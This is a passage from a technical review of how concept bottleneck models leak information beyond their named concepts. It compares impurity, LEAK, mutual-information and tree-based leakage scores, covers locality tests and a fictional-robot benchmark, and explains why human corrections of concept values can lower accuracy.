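To validate the score, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed soft values by hand for five correlated concepts. In the pure version, a value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each of these ranges into 16 intervals and used the choice of interval to encode the other four concepts. Any single value therefore determined all five concepts, but a threshold at 0.5 gave the same results as in the pure version. The OIS was 0.05 for the pure values and 0.23 for the impure ones. Three of four established measures from research on disentanglement, which studies how to represent independent factors separately, showed no significant difference between the versions, and the fourth changed by less than half a percentage point.

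The OIS detected the impurity but greatly understated it. Any two of the true concepts agree about 58% of the time, so a helper that fully decoded the impure values would exceed the oracle by 0.42 in each of the 20 entries off the diagonal. The score would then be

(2/5) √(20 × 0.42²) ≈ 0.75.

The measured 0.23 suggests that the helpers missed most of the code, probably because each interval was only about 0.003 wide. This is a serious limit for models with strong concept supervision, where any extra information has to fit into small differences like these. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested larger helpers on a set of simple images and found that the scores settled at about 32 hidden units, but a stable score can still be too low.

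### The Niche Impurity Score

The OIS tests one unit at a time, so it misses information that only appears when units are combined. Suppose the value for "black wings" is slightly higher in bright photographs, and the value for "black tail" is slightly higher in bright photographs of birds with hooked beaks and in dark photographs of other birds. If half of the photographs of hooked-beaked birds and half of the photographs of other birds are bright, neither value alone gives any information about whether the beak is hooked, but the two together determine it.

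The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) is designed to find such combinations. For a concept i and a threshold β between 0 and 1, the units whose absolute correlation with the true concept exceeds β form its niche. A small network then tries to predict the concept from the units outside the niche, and its AUC is the niche impurity NIᵢ(β). The score averages this over all concepts and thresholds:

NIS = ∫₀¹ (1/k) Σᵢ NIᵢ(β) dβ.

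In the example, both units are uncorrelated with the beak, so they stay outside its niche and the network can learn to combine them.

Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract how well the true concepts predict one another. The hand-made pure values scored 0.66 and the impure ones 0.72, so most of the impure values' distance from 0.5 came from correlations in the data. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores to measure leakage and describes an NIS of 0.5 as no impurity, but a pure model can be expected to reach 0.5 only if the true concepts are independent.

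More worryingly, Parisini and colleagues found that the NIS tended to be lower where leakage was higher across the pairs of models they compared. This may be because a unit that leaks a lot of information about a concept also becomes correlated with it. The unit then enters that concept's niche, and the NIS excludes it at most thresholds.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report better results on trained models. They took images of simple shapes and gave each a background colour specific to its label with a probability of 75%. They then tested models on images without these colours. A CBM trained on the coloured images predicted the concepts about as well as one trained on the original images, but it predicted the label much worse, although the concepts fully determine the label. Both impurity scores were higher for the model trained on coloured images, which fits their explanation that its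 concept values also encoded the background. In another comparison, corrections lowered the accuracy of a model with logits and raised that of a model with probabilities, and the logit model had the higher scores. But the NIS did not show the expected difference between logits and probabilities on the synthetic image set Shapes3D.

### Predicting the label from irrelevant concepts

Neither impurity score uses the label, so both fail to flag a concept value that reveals the species but no other concept. A direct test for label information is to predict the label from concepts known to be irrelevant to it. The parity experiment did this with two concepts that were always absent.

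Real concept sets rarely contain concepts that are completely irrelevant. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* therefore extends the test to all the concepts with a score called LEAK. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, with the weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, it trains one linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ learned concepts. It compares them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1:

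gap(ℓ) = F1(learned, ℓ) − F1(true, ℓ).

LEAK is the average of the positive gaps, scaled so that its maximum is 1. This is equivalent to

LEAK = Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0) / Σ (1 − F1(true, ℓ)),

so the score is the share of the possible improvement over the true concepts that the learned concepts achieve. Here is an invented example with three concepts.

| Concepts used | F1, true | F1, learned | Positive gap | Possible improvement |
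|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| First two | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 |

LEAK is 0.40 / 1.00 = 0.40. With all three concepts, the learned values do worse than the true ones, so comparing only the complete sets would not have revealed the leakage.

The score has limitations too. An inaccurate concept predictor loses legitimate information about the label, and this loss can cancel out a leak in the score. A linear classifier also misses label information encoded non-linearly. With 200 bird species, correlating concepts with the label requires assigning each species an arbitrary number, which affects the order of the concepts.

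### Leakage in models supervised by foundation models

The same study used LEAK to compare an ordinary CBM, trained on human annotations, with four models that got their concept information from foundation models. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP scores, and VLG-CBM uses an object detector. The fourth, Naïve, learns from the yes-or-no answers of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. All five used the same human-written list of concepts. The tasks were to detect a red pill shape in Shapes3D, predict the annotated gender of a celebrity in CelebA, and identify the species in CUB. Each cell gives the LEAK score, with the F1 score for the label in brackets.

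| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| Naïve | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| LaBo | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

The clearest case of leakage is LF-CBM on Shapes3D. CLIP's concept annotations matched the true ones poorly, with average precision of 0.32 and average recall of 0.30, yet LF-CBM predicted the label almost perfectly. VLG-CBM had a low LEAK score on the same images, but this seems to be because its concept values contained little label information of any kind, as its label predictions were close to random.

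On CelebA, every model still had a positive gap when the classifiers used all 39 concepts. The learned values therefore held information about the label that a linear classifier could not get from the full set of true concepts, such as other cues in the picture. The ordinary CBM and LaBo had almost the same score, but LaBo leaked a little in every concept, while most of the CBM's leakage came from a few, especially "big lips" and "bald". Naïve's score of 0.99 may come partly from its annotations. The prompt included the class of each image before the question about whether a concept was present, so the label could influence LLaVA's answer.

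On the bird dataset, CUB, the CBM with human annotations leaked the most, which is the reverse of what one might expect. Yet the study's version of the OIS gives that model the best score on CUB (0.09, compared with 0.16 for LF-CBM). The two rankings can both be right, because the OIS also penalises missing information, and LF-CBM predicted the bird concepts poorly. The study computes its OIS from a different measure of predictive strength and omits the square root, so its values aren't comparable with those of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

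Overall, supervision by a foundation model made the concepts less accurate, but whether it also increased leakage depended on the dataset.

### Which part of the image a concept uses

Input tests check whether a concept prediction depends on the right part of the image. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an output. Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for bird concepts, using training images on which the models had predicted the concepts correctly. They found that "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, not just the wing, and that none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour".

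The saliency maps looked similar for joint and independent models. The label loss never affects the concept predictor in an independent model, so that loss can't be the only cause of the pattern in the maps. The class-level annotations are a more likely cause, because a model that recognises the species from the whole bird can predict every attribute. Margeloiu and colleagues also cautioned that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs.

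In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) changed the images instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels enough to predict it, and say that a model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect the prediction. Their most demanding test, "locality leakage", searches for the change outside the region that alters the concept prediction most. Despite its name, it measures sensitivity to pixels outside the region, not extra information in a concept value.

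They first applied it to synthetic images with a square or a triangle at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so a shape could not be predicted from the others. All the models predicted the concepts perfectly, but the search could change their predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for networks with seven layers.

Such specially designed changes may never occur in practice, so Raman and colleagues also covered parts of the image with a black patch. The table shows how much the prediction for a concept changed on average when the patch covered that concept's region or the region of an unrelated concept. COCO is a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and its concepts include the presence of a bowl.

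| Dataset | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the synthetic images, the model relied mostly on the correct shape, although its locality leakage was 1.0, the maximum. The search therefore shows that irrelevant pixels can change a prediction, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on them. On the bird photographs, covering the tail affected predictions of the tail concepts barely more than covering another part did. Raman and colleagues suggest that the models infer the colour of a tail from the head or body, which they can still do when the tail is hidden.

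They offer a theorem to explain why correlated concepts allow this. Suppose s known concept values each imply the value of an unknown concept with probability at least 1 − α, and each occurs in at least a share β of examples. Some predictor can then determine the unknown concept from the known ones with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

With ten such clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the clues were independent, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. If ten attributes always occur together, they provide no more information than one clue, and the bound can fail.

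### Why using the wrong region doesn't prove leakage

A concept predictor that looks at the whole bird has access to the other attributes and the species, so its value can easily vary with them. Using the wrong region therefore makes leakage more likely, but leakage depends on what the value contains, not on where the information came from. If black tails and black heads always occur together, a model could read the tail colour from the head and output exactly 0 or 1, and that value would hold nothing beyond the concept. A model can also leak while using the right pixels, for instance if its "black wings" value varies with a wing shape that identifies the species.

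Raman and colleagues found that the two properties don't always vary together. Across networks of different depths trained on the two-shape images, the OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, while locality leakage varied widely. Adding a side channel, which Havasi and colleagues had proposed to counter leakage, didn't reduce locality leakage.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, looked for conditions under which a CBM uses the right region. They generated pictures of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the type of poker hand as the label. In two versions, the hands came from the full pack of 52 cards and the combinations varied. In a third, class-level version, each type of hand always had the same three cards. Concept accuracy was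 above 99.9% in all three versions.

The researchers then measured how much of the positive relevance in the saliency maps fell on the correct card. For most concepts in the two varied versions, the share was 70% to 80%. A network trained without the concept loss reached 30% to 40%, which is about chance level with three cards. In the class-level version, the share was low for most concepts. For example, the two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the training data which was which. The model did highlight the right card for the four of clubs, which appeared in two different types of hand.

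Furby and colleagues conclude that CBMs need accurate annotations and varied combinations of concepts. Raman and colleagues found that more varied combinations made concept predictions more stable. The evidence from real images is weaker. On chest X-rays with concepts annotated for each image, the saliency maps differed between concepts, but even for the best concept, less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the areas radiologists had marked. With class-level concepts, the maps highlighted similar areas for every concept. Those models also had fewer training images and lower concept accuracy, so the lack of variety may not be the only reason the maps were similar.

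The playing-card concepts were also impure, even when the saliency maps highlighted the right region. The OIS was 0.19 and 0.21 for the varied versions and 0.26 for the class-level one. In the class-level model, the value for the four of clubs accurately predicted the six and nine of diamonds, which never appear in the same hand as that card. The saliency maps could not have revealed this, because they showed hands that contained the four of clubs. To predict the diamonds, the value for the four of clubs must also vary among hands without that card, where there is no correct region to highlight.

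## Measuring leakage with mutual information

The impurity scores mostly miss leaked information about the label. Two 2025 proposals instead turn the mutual-information definitions of leakage into scores. Parisini and colleagues score one concept at a time, while Makonnen and colleagues score all the concepts together. The two approaches can give opposite results on whether a model leaks.

### The concepts-task and interconcept scores

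The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

Dividing by H(Y) expresses the excess as a share of the label's uncertainty, so the score lies between 0 and 1. In the majority-of-three example, a true concept gives 0.19 bits of information about a label with an entropy of one bit. If the model's value for that concept gives 0.59 bits, the score is 0.40. A negative difference means the model predicts the concept poorly, and the score then counts as zero. The CTL of a model is the average score over its concepts.

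The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares two different concepts i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

The second term removes the correlation between the true concepts, and the model's ICL is the average over all pairs. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the condition for interconcept leakage as I(Ĉᵢ;Cᵢ) > I(Cᵢ;Cᵢ), with the same index throughout. This can never hold, because no variable can carry more information about a concept than the concept itself. The condition should be I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), where Cⱼ is a second concept.

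Even with the index corrected, this condition differs from what the ICL measures, because the ICL compares two predicted values with each other. In the earlier bird example, black wings and black tails agree 80% of the time. Suppose a model predicts both attributes perfectly, but both values are also slightly higher in bright photographs, and half of the photographs are bright. Each value then has two bits of entropy. The two values share 1.28 bits, of which 0.28 come from the correlation between the true concepts and one comes from the lighting. The ICL is 1.28/2 − 0.28 = 0.36, although the predicted wing value gives no more information about the true tail colour than the true wing colour does.

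*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the same two scores but normalises the ICL differently. It subtracts the true concepts' mutual information before dividing by the entropies of the predicted values. In the bird example, this gives (1.28 − 0.28)/2 = 0.50 instead of 0.36, so ICL values from different papers may not be comparable.

Parisini and colleagues also give a rule for comparing two models. Model A leaks more than model B if both scores are higher for A with high statistical confidence, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher for A and the other is higher for B, the comparison is inconclusive. They used this rule to count how often incomplete concept sets or linear label predictors increased leakage.

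### How well the scores predict the effect of corrections

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores against what happens when someone corrects every concept. Their intervention score is

S = (accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives true concepts).

A score of zero means that the model's label predictor predicts labels from the true concepts as well as a predictor trained on them does. A high score means that it relies on information the true concepts do not contain.

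One comparison shows why ordinary accuracy cannot replace such a test. The researchers trained two soft CBMs on the synthetic images of Shapes3D, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the label with 1.000 accuracy. Correcting all the concepts left the first model's label accuracy unchanged but lowered the second's by 67 percentage points. The CTL and ICL clearly separated the two models, as they did for two other pairs with nearly equal accuracy. The confidence intervals of the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) were too wide to separate the models in any of the pairs.

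They then trained soft and logit CBMs at six to nine values of λ per dataset and computed how strongly each leakage score correlates with the intervention score. The first three datasets in the table below each appear in two versions, one with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related concepts. dSprites is another set of synthetic images of simple shapes.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
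|---|---|---|---|
| Majority data, weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Majority data, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

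The correlation was statistically significant on all eight datasets for the CTL, five for the ICL and three for the OIS. The CTL outperformed the OIS on every dataset, but the ICL did slightly worse than the OIS on three, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform it on all eight. The CTL is still far from a complete predictor of the intervention score, since its correlation of 0.49 on the skin lesions accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

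Much of the correlation may come from λ. A model with a low λ leaks more and also responds worse to corrections, so any measure that tracks λ will correlate with the intervention score. The pairs with equal accuracy are better evidence, but two of them also differ in λ. The third compares a soft and a logit CBM on the majority data, both with λ = 5. The intervention score was 0.30 for the logit model and zero for the soft one. However, replacing a logit requires choosing which logit value stands for "present", so part of that gap could come from the replacement values.

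Raising λ eventually stops helping and can even do harm, so Parisini and colleagues also propose using the scores to find the range of λ where leakage is lowest for a given dataset and type of model. Comparing label accuracy could not have revealed this range for Shapes3D, where the models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 were equally accurate.

Computing the scores separately for each concept shows which concepts leak. In one pair of models on dSprites, some concepts leaked much more in one model than in the other, while the fourth concept leaked about equally in both. Parisini and colleagues suggest using these values to identify which concepts are risky to correct.

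### What predicted concepts add to known ones

The measure of Makonnen and colleagues is the conditional mutual information

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average −log q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates the corresponding entropy. The difference between the two averages is the estimated leakage.

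This works only if the classifiers' probabilities are realistic. A classifier that is right 80% of the time but always assigns its prediction a probability of 99% has a needlessly high loss. Makonnen and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a single constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy.

Even after scaling, the loss of an imperfect classifier exceeds the true entropy by some error E. The estimate is therefore

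I(Y;Ĉ|C) + E(true concepts only) − E(true and predicted concepts).

Suppose the true leakage is 0.10 bits. If the first error is 0.03 and the second is 0.15, the estimate is −0.02 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. This can easily happen with little data, because the second classifier has twice as many inputs and overfits more. The estimate can also be positive for a model that leaks nothing, if the label depends on the true concepts in a way that the first classifier is too simple to learn.

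Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the result by I(Y;X|C), the information about the label that the input contains but the concepts lack. This would give the share of the available information that leaks, but it requires a third classifier trained directly on the input. The ratio is also undefined when the concept set is complete, because I(Y;X|C) is then zero.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from the same conditional quantity but estimates it with a decision tree, which sorts examples into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. The method first grows a tree on the true binary concepts until no further split is possible without making a group too small. Within each final group, it replaces the concepts already used on the way there with their predicted probabilities and tries to split the group again. If a question such as "is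 the probability of a solid breast pattern below 0.7?" now separates the labels, the split's information gain is the leakage:

leakage = H(Y in the group) − average H(Y in the two new groups),

where the average is weighted by the sizes of the new groups.

For example, the paper sorts images of the digits 6, 8 and 9 into fifteen groups by length, thickness and width. With a sequentially trained concept predictor, three groups could be split further. In one of them, splitting on the predicted probability of "large length" gave 0.23 bits of information about the digit and raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. With joint training, the corresponding split gave 0.97 bits and an accuracy of 81%. Measuring each group separately locates leakage much more precisely than a single score for the whole model, and later work can use the same trees to restrict leakage to particular groups.

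The paper also reports that the total information gain on the CUB birds fell as the researchers added more groups of attributes to the concept set. But this total sums the gains of all splits without weighting them by group size, so it can greatly exceed the conditional mutual information I(Y;Ĉ|C). For example, a gain of 0.23 bits in a group with 5% of the examples adds 0.23 bits to the total but only about 0.01 bits to I(Y;Ĉ|C). The method also conditions on the final group, whose examples can have different concept values. A soft value that reveals one of those other concepts can then count as leakage even if the full set of true concepts determines the label.

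### Makonnen and colleagues' synthetic tests

Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimator on synthetic data in which they could control the amount of leakage. Each example has d features drawn from a normal distribution. The first b features determine the true concepts through random weights. The predicted concepts are generated without a trained model, as sigmoid functions of the same weighted sums, plus a leakage term computed from the remaining d − b features, plus noise. The label has five classes and depends on the true concepts and the leakage term through a small random network. Raising b leaves fewer features for the leakage term, so the leakage estimate should fall.

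They varied the number of examples (500, 2,000 or 10,000), features (500 or 2,500) and concepts (50 or 200), as well as the level of noise. For each combination they tested 30 values of b, with five runs each, and three types of classifier:

| Classifier | Behaviour of the leakage estimate |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, which adds decision trees that correct earlier ones | Falls most consistently as b rises, rarely negative |
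| Neural network with one hidden layer | Clear trend with low noise, unstable with high noise |
| Random forest, which averages separately grown trees | Small, often negative, with little trend in noisy or small datasets |

The estimate generally fell as b rose, and it was more stable with more examples and less noise. It followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 features than with 500. Estimates were lower with 200 concepts than with 50, and they fell more consistently. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger bottleneck encodes the true concepts more faithfully, but they trained no concept predictor in these tests, so the explanation fits the constructed data poorly.

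Makonnen and colleagues test only whether the estimate moves in the right direction. They don't compare it with the true value of I(Y;Ĉ|C), so an estimate could be off by a factor of two and still pass. The tests also use extreme leakage. If the features have a variance of about 1, then with d = 500 and b = 450 each leakage value has a standard deviation of about √50 ≈ 7, while a concept can only be 0 or 1. The label therefore depends mostly on the leakage term even near the lowest leakage level tested. A well-supervised CBM leaks much less, and the tests don't show whether the estimator could detect that smaller amount.

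These large values may also favour XGBoost, because they push most of the constructed concept probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where a small neural network can hardly distinguish them. A decision tree depends only on the order of the values, so it can still separate 0.0001 from 0.00001.

In a first trial with trained models, the researchers fitted joint soft CBMs to 10,000 synthetic examples. The estimated leakage fell as λ rose for every number of concepts they tried, as it did with the CTL and ICL. The estimates were lower than those for the constructed values. The researchers had not yet applied the measure to real data.

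### Why the scores can disagree

Let the label consist of two independent fair bits, C and Z, so that it has four classes and H(Y) = 2. The only named concept is C, but the unit with that name carries Z instead. The true concept gives one bit about the label, and so does the unit:

I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The CTL is therefore zero. But once C is known, the label depends only on Z, which the unit reveals completely, so I(Y;Ĉ|C) = 1 bit. The CTL misses this leak because it compares only the amounts of information, and the unit's bit about Z offsets the missing bit about C.

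Concept accuracy would reveal the problem with this model, since its unit is right about C only half the time. A milder version is harder to notice. Suppose the unit outputs 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.1. Whether the output is above 0.5 predicts C correctly 90% of the time, and which of the two values on that side it takes predicts Z correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. The unit then carries 0.53 bits about C and 0.39 bits about Z. Their sum, 0.92 bits, is still less than the one bit the true concept gives, so the CTL is again zero, while the conditional measure gives 0.39 bits.

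The scores also disagree in the other direction. In the earlier example where the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, each predicted value revealed the label completely, while each true concept alone gave no information about the label. The CTL is 1, its maximum, but the conditional measure is zero, as it is for any model with a complete concept set. The conditional measure therefore cannot detect that one concept's value supplies information that should come from another, which can matter a great deal to someone who corrects a single concept.

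The measure can condition on either the true concepts or the model's own predictions after a threshold. The *Tree-Based* paper's definition does not specify which, but its method grows the trees on the true values. The table also includes the earlier example of a concept identical to the label.

| Example | CTL | Bits added to true concepts | Bits added to thresholded predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
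| Unit carries only Z | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit carries most of C and part of Z | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Label is "exactly one" of two concepts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept is identical to the label | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

With thresholded predictions as the reference, the unit that carries only Z has no leakage, because its values are already binary and a threshold doesn't change them. This reference can never detect leakage in a model that passes hard concepts to its label predictor, even if those concepts encode something other than what they name. It also counts the 0.09 bits in the last row as leakage, although they come only from justified confidence about the concept. A developer can use it to measure how much label information a threshold would remove, but true concepts are the better reference for judging whether the named concepts can explain the prediction.

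### Estimating information in continuous values and vectors

For binary concepts, one can estimate mutual information by counting how often each combination of values occurs. This doesn't work for soft concepts because almost every value occurs only once. Parisini and colleagues instead use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which is based on distances between examples. To estimate I(A;B), it finds the three examples most similar to a given one in A and B together, and counts how many examples lie within the distance of the third in A alone and in B alone. The more strongly A and B are related, the fewer examples are close in one but not the other, so the counts are lower and the estimate is higher.

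Another problem with the ICL is that it divides by the entropies of the predicted values, and the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale and can be negative. A value spread evenly over a range of width 4 has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while one spread evenly over a range of width 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 8 adds three bits to each entropy but leaves the mutual information the same, so the ICL can change even when leakage doesn't. The ICL is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only for discrete values. The CTL avoids these problems because it divides by the entropy of the label, which is discrete in these experiments.

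Setting negative differences to zero also biases both scores upwards. Suppose two concepts don't leak, but estimation errors give them differences of +0.02 and −0.02. Setting the second to zero makes the average 0.01 instead of zero. Parisini and colleagues found that both scores are close to zero for hard CBMs, while the OIS is about as high for them as for some leaky soft models. This supports their scores, but the test compares binary predictions with binary concepts, so it doesn't show that a soft model without leakage would also score close to zero. Some of the leakage that remained at high λ could therefore be estimation error.

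Estimation is harder when a model passes on a vector for each concept, as concept embedding models (CEMs) do. In a space with many dimensions, even the nearest examples are far apart, and the bias of the estimate depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting an estimate for a single binary concept from one for a 16-dimensional vector would mix leakage with this bias. Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with the true concept for CEMs and report only the average of I(Ĉᵢ;Y)/H(Y), where Ĉᵢ is now the vector, to compare CEMs with one another. To measure information about other concepts, they estimate the mutual information between each vector and the true value of another concept, which involves 17 dimensions rather than the 32 needed for two vectors.

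By these measures, CEMs whose vectors held more information about the label also predicted it better, while their concept accuracy was unrelated to their label accuracy. Stronger concept supervision lowered the CTL and ICL of the probabilities shown to people but increased the information that the vectors held about other concepts. Someone who measured only the probabilities would conclude that leakage had gone down. Some of the increase may be legitimate where the true concepts are correlated, because a vector that represents its own concept better will also predict related concepts better, and this measure has no baseline to account for that.

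### A benchmark with fictional robots

*Measuring What Matters* tests models on a task where the correct rule from concepts to label is known. The models classify small generated images of robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". The label depends on features such as the shape of the head, ears and feet, and no single feature decides it. This setup lets researchers choose which concepts to annotate and know exactly what is missing.

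In the version used to measure leakage, models learn 12 concepts that annotators could plausibly have listed, six of which describe particular types of foot. The rule depends only on whether the feet are pointy or flat, but 40% of the test robots have a type of foot that did not appear in training, so all six foot concepts are absent for them. The concept set is therefore incomplete, because only the image shows whether these robots' feet are pointy.

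The table gives the CTL and ICL of four models, each from a single training run. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the affected robots, in percentage points, from a separate test over ten runs. In that test, the researchers rounded selected concept predictions to "present" or "absent". Rounding doesn't correct wrong predictions, so a drop in accuracy means that it removed information the model was using.

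| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The two classes are equally common, so H(Y) is one bit. The ordinary CBM's score therefore corresponds to an average excess of about 0.05 bits per concept. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, and rounding the concept predictions made no difference to its accuracy, so the model doesn't seem to have used the extra information the CTL detected.

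The energy-based CBM has by far the lowest scores because it predicts the label from the image. When someone replaces a concept, it predicts the label from the concept values instead, so its accuracy can fall even though its CTL is near zero. Ranking the models by CTL would favour the one that bypasses its concepts most directly. Each model was run only once, so the small difference between the CEM and the probabilistic CBM could be chance.

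The CEM and the probabilistic CBM pass vectors to the label predictor, so scores computed from their concept predictions can miss information in the vectors. In four further runs, a classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat feet with at least 99% accuracy, although all six foot concepts were absent. A classifier trained on the familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors therefore contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could make little use of. Even a perfect estimate of the mutual information would include all of this information as leakage.

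## Why human corrections of concepts can fail

Replacing a predicted concept with its true value can turn a correct label prediction into a wrong one. This can happen because the correction erases information that the label predictor was using, or because it gives the label predictor values unlike those it was trained on.

### Correcting fur and tail

In the earlier cat and dog example, every animal has fur and a tail, and the label predictor gives "cat" a probability of σ(50 × (fur − tail)), so it predicts "cat" when the fur value is higher than the tail value. Suppose a dog gets 0.8 for fur and 0.9 for tail. The difference is −0.1, so the model correctly predicts "dog" and gives "cat" a probability of only 0.7%. If a person then confirms that the dog has fur by setting that value to 1, the difference becomes +0.1 and the model wrongly predicts "cat" with a probability of 99.3%. If she also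 sets the tail value to 1, the difference is zero and the model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50% each. The table shows fur − tail and the prediction after each correction.

| Animal | No correction | Fur set to 1 | Tail set to 1 | Both set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.1, cat | +0.2, cat | −0.1, dog | 0, tie |
| Dog | −0.1, dog | +0.1, cat | −0.2, dog | 0, tie |

The model is always right without corrections, but it calls every animal a cat after a correction to fur and a dog after a correction to tail.

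According to Havasi and colleagues, such failures occur because setting fur to 1 erases whatever its exact value encoded. This fully explains the ties, because once both values are 1 for every animal, no label predictor can tell the animals apart. Only another concept, such as retractable claws, would help.

When a person corrects only fur, the tail value still identifies the animal, at 0.8 for a cat and 0.9 for a dog, so erasure doesn't fully explain the resulting errors. The fur value minus the tail value is now +0.2 for cats and +0.1 for dogs, and a label predictor with a cut-off of 0.15 would classify both correctly. This one uses a cut-off of zero because the differences in training were only about ±0.1. Verghese and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of harm from correcting only some of the concepts.

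Unfamiliar values can cause errors even when nothing leaks. Suppose a label is 1 when at least two of three concepts are present. The concept predictor gives 0 or 1 for the first two but 0.4 or 0.6 for the third, always on the correct side of 0.5. These values hold exactly the same information as the true concepts. To count all three equally, the label predictor must give the third a weight of five:

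score = (ĉ₁ − 0.5) + (ĉ₂ − 0.5) + 5(ĉ₃ − 0.5),

and it predicts 1 if the score is positive. If only the third concept is present, the score is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, which correctly gives label 0. Changing the third value from 0.6 to 1 raises the score to +1.5, so a true correction produces a wrong label.

Corrections also help, because some of the replaced values were wrong. The usual tests replace a concept's value whether or not the model predicted it correctly. A more accurate concept predictor leaves fewer errors for these replacements to fix, but they still erase just as much leaked information. A person who edits only the values she can see are wrong would probably do less harm than the tests suggest.

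### Percentile values for logits

Unfamiliar values are a particular problem for models that pass on logits. Koh and colleagues set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". This keeps the logit within the range seen in training, but the percentiles cover all the training photographs, including those of birds without the attribute.

Setting a corrected logit to the 95th percentile can make the correction very weak for rare attributes. The bird data include attributes found in only ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs. Suppose that birds without such an attribute get logits from −8 to −2, while birds with it get logits from 1 to 7. About 95% of the logits belong to birds without the attribute, so the 95th percentile falls near the gap between −2 and 1. The correction would then lower a correct logit of 5 to a value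 that indicates an uncertain prediction.

The combination of values can also be unfamiliar even when each value is familiar. After a person has corrected dozens of attributes, each has one of its two percentile values, which probably never happens with a real photograph.

Koh and colleagues' results suggest that the choice matters. Corrections improved their bird models except the joint one that passed logits to the label predictor, and they helped that model too when it passed probabilities instead. But this change also altered the label predictor's training inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the percentiles. Corrections can also fail without percentiles. They failed for the joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, whose concept values matched the true ratings less well.

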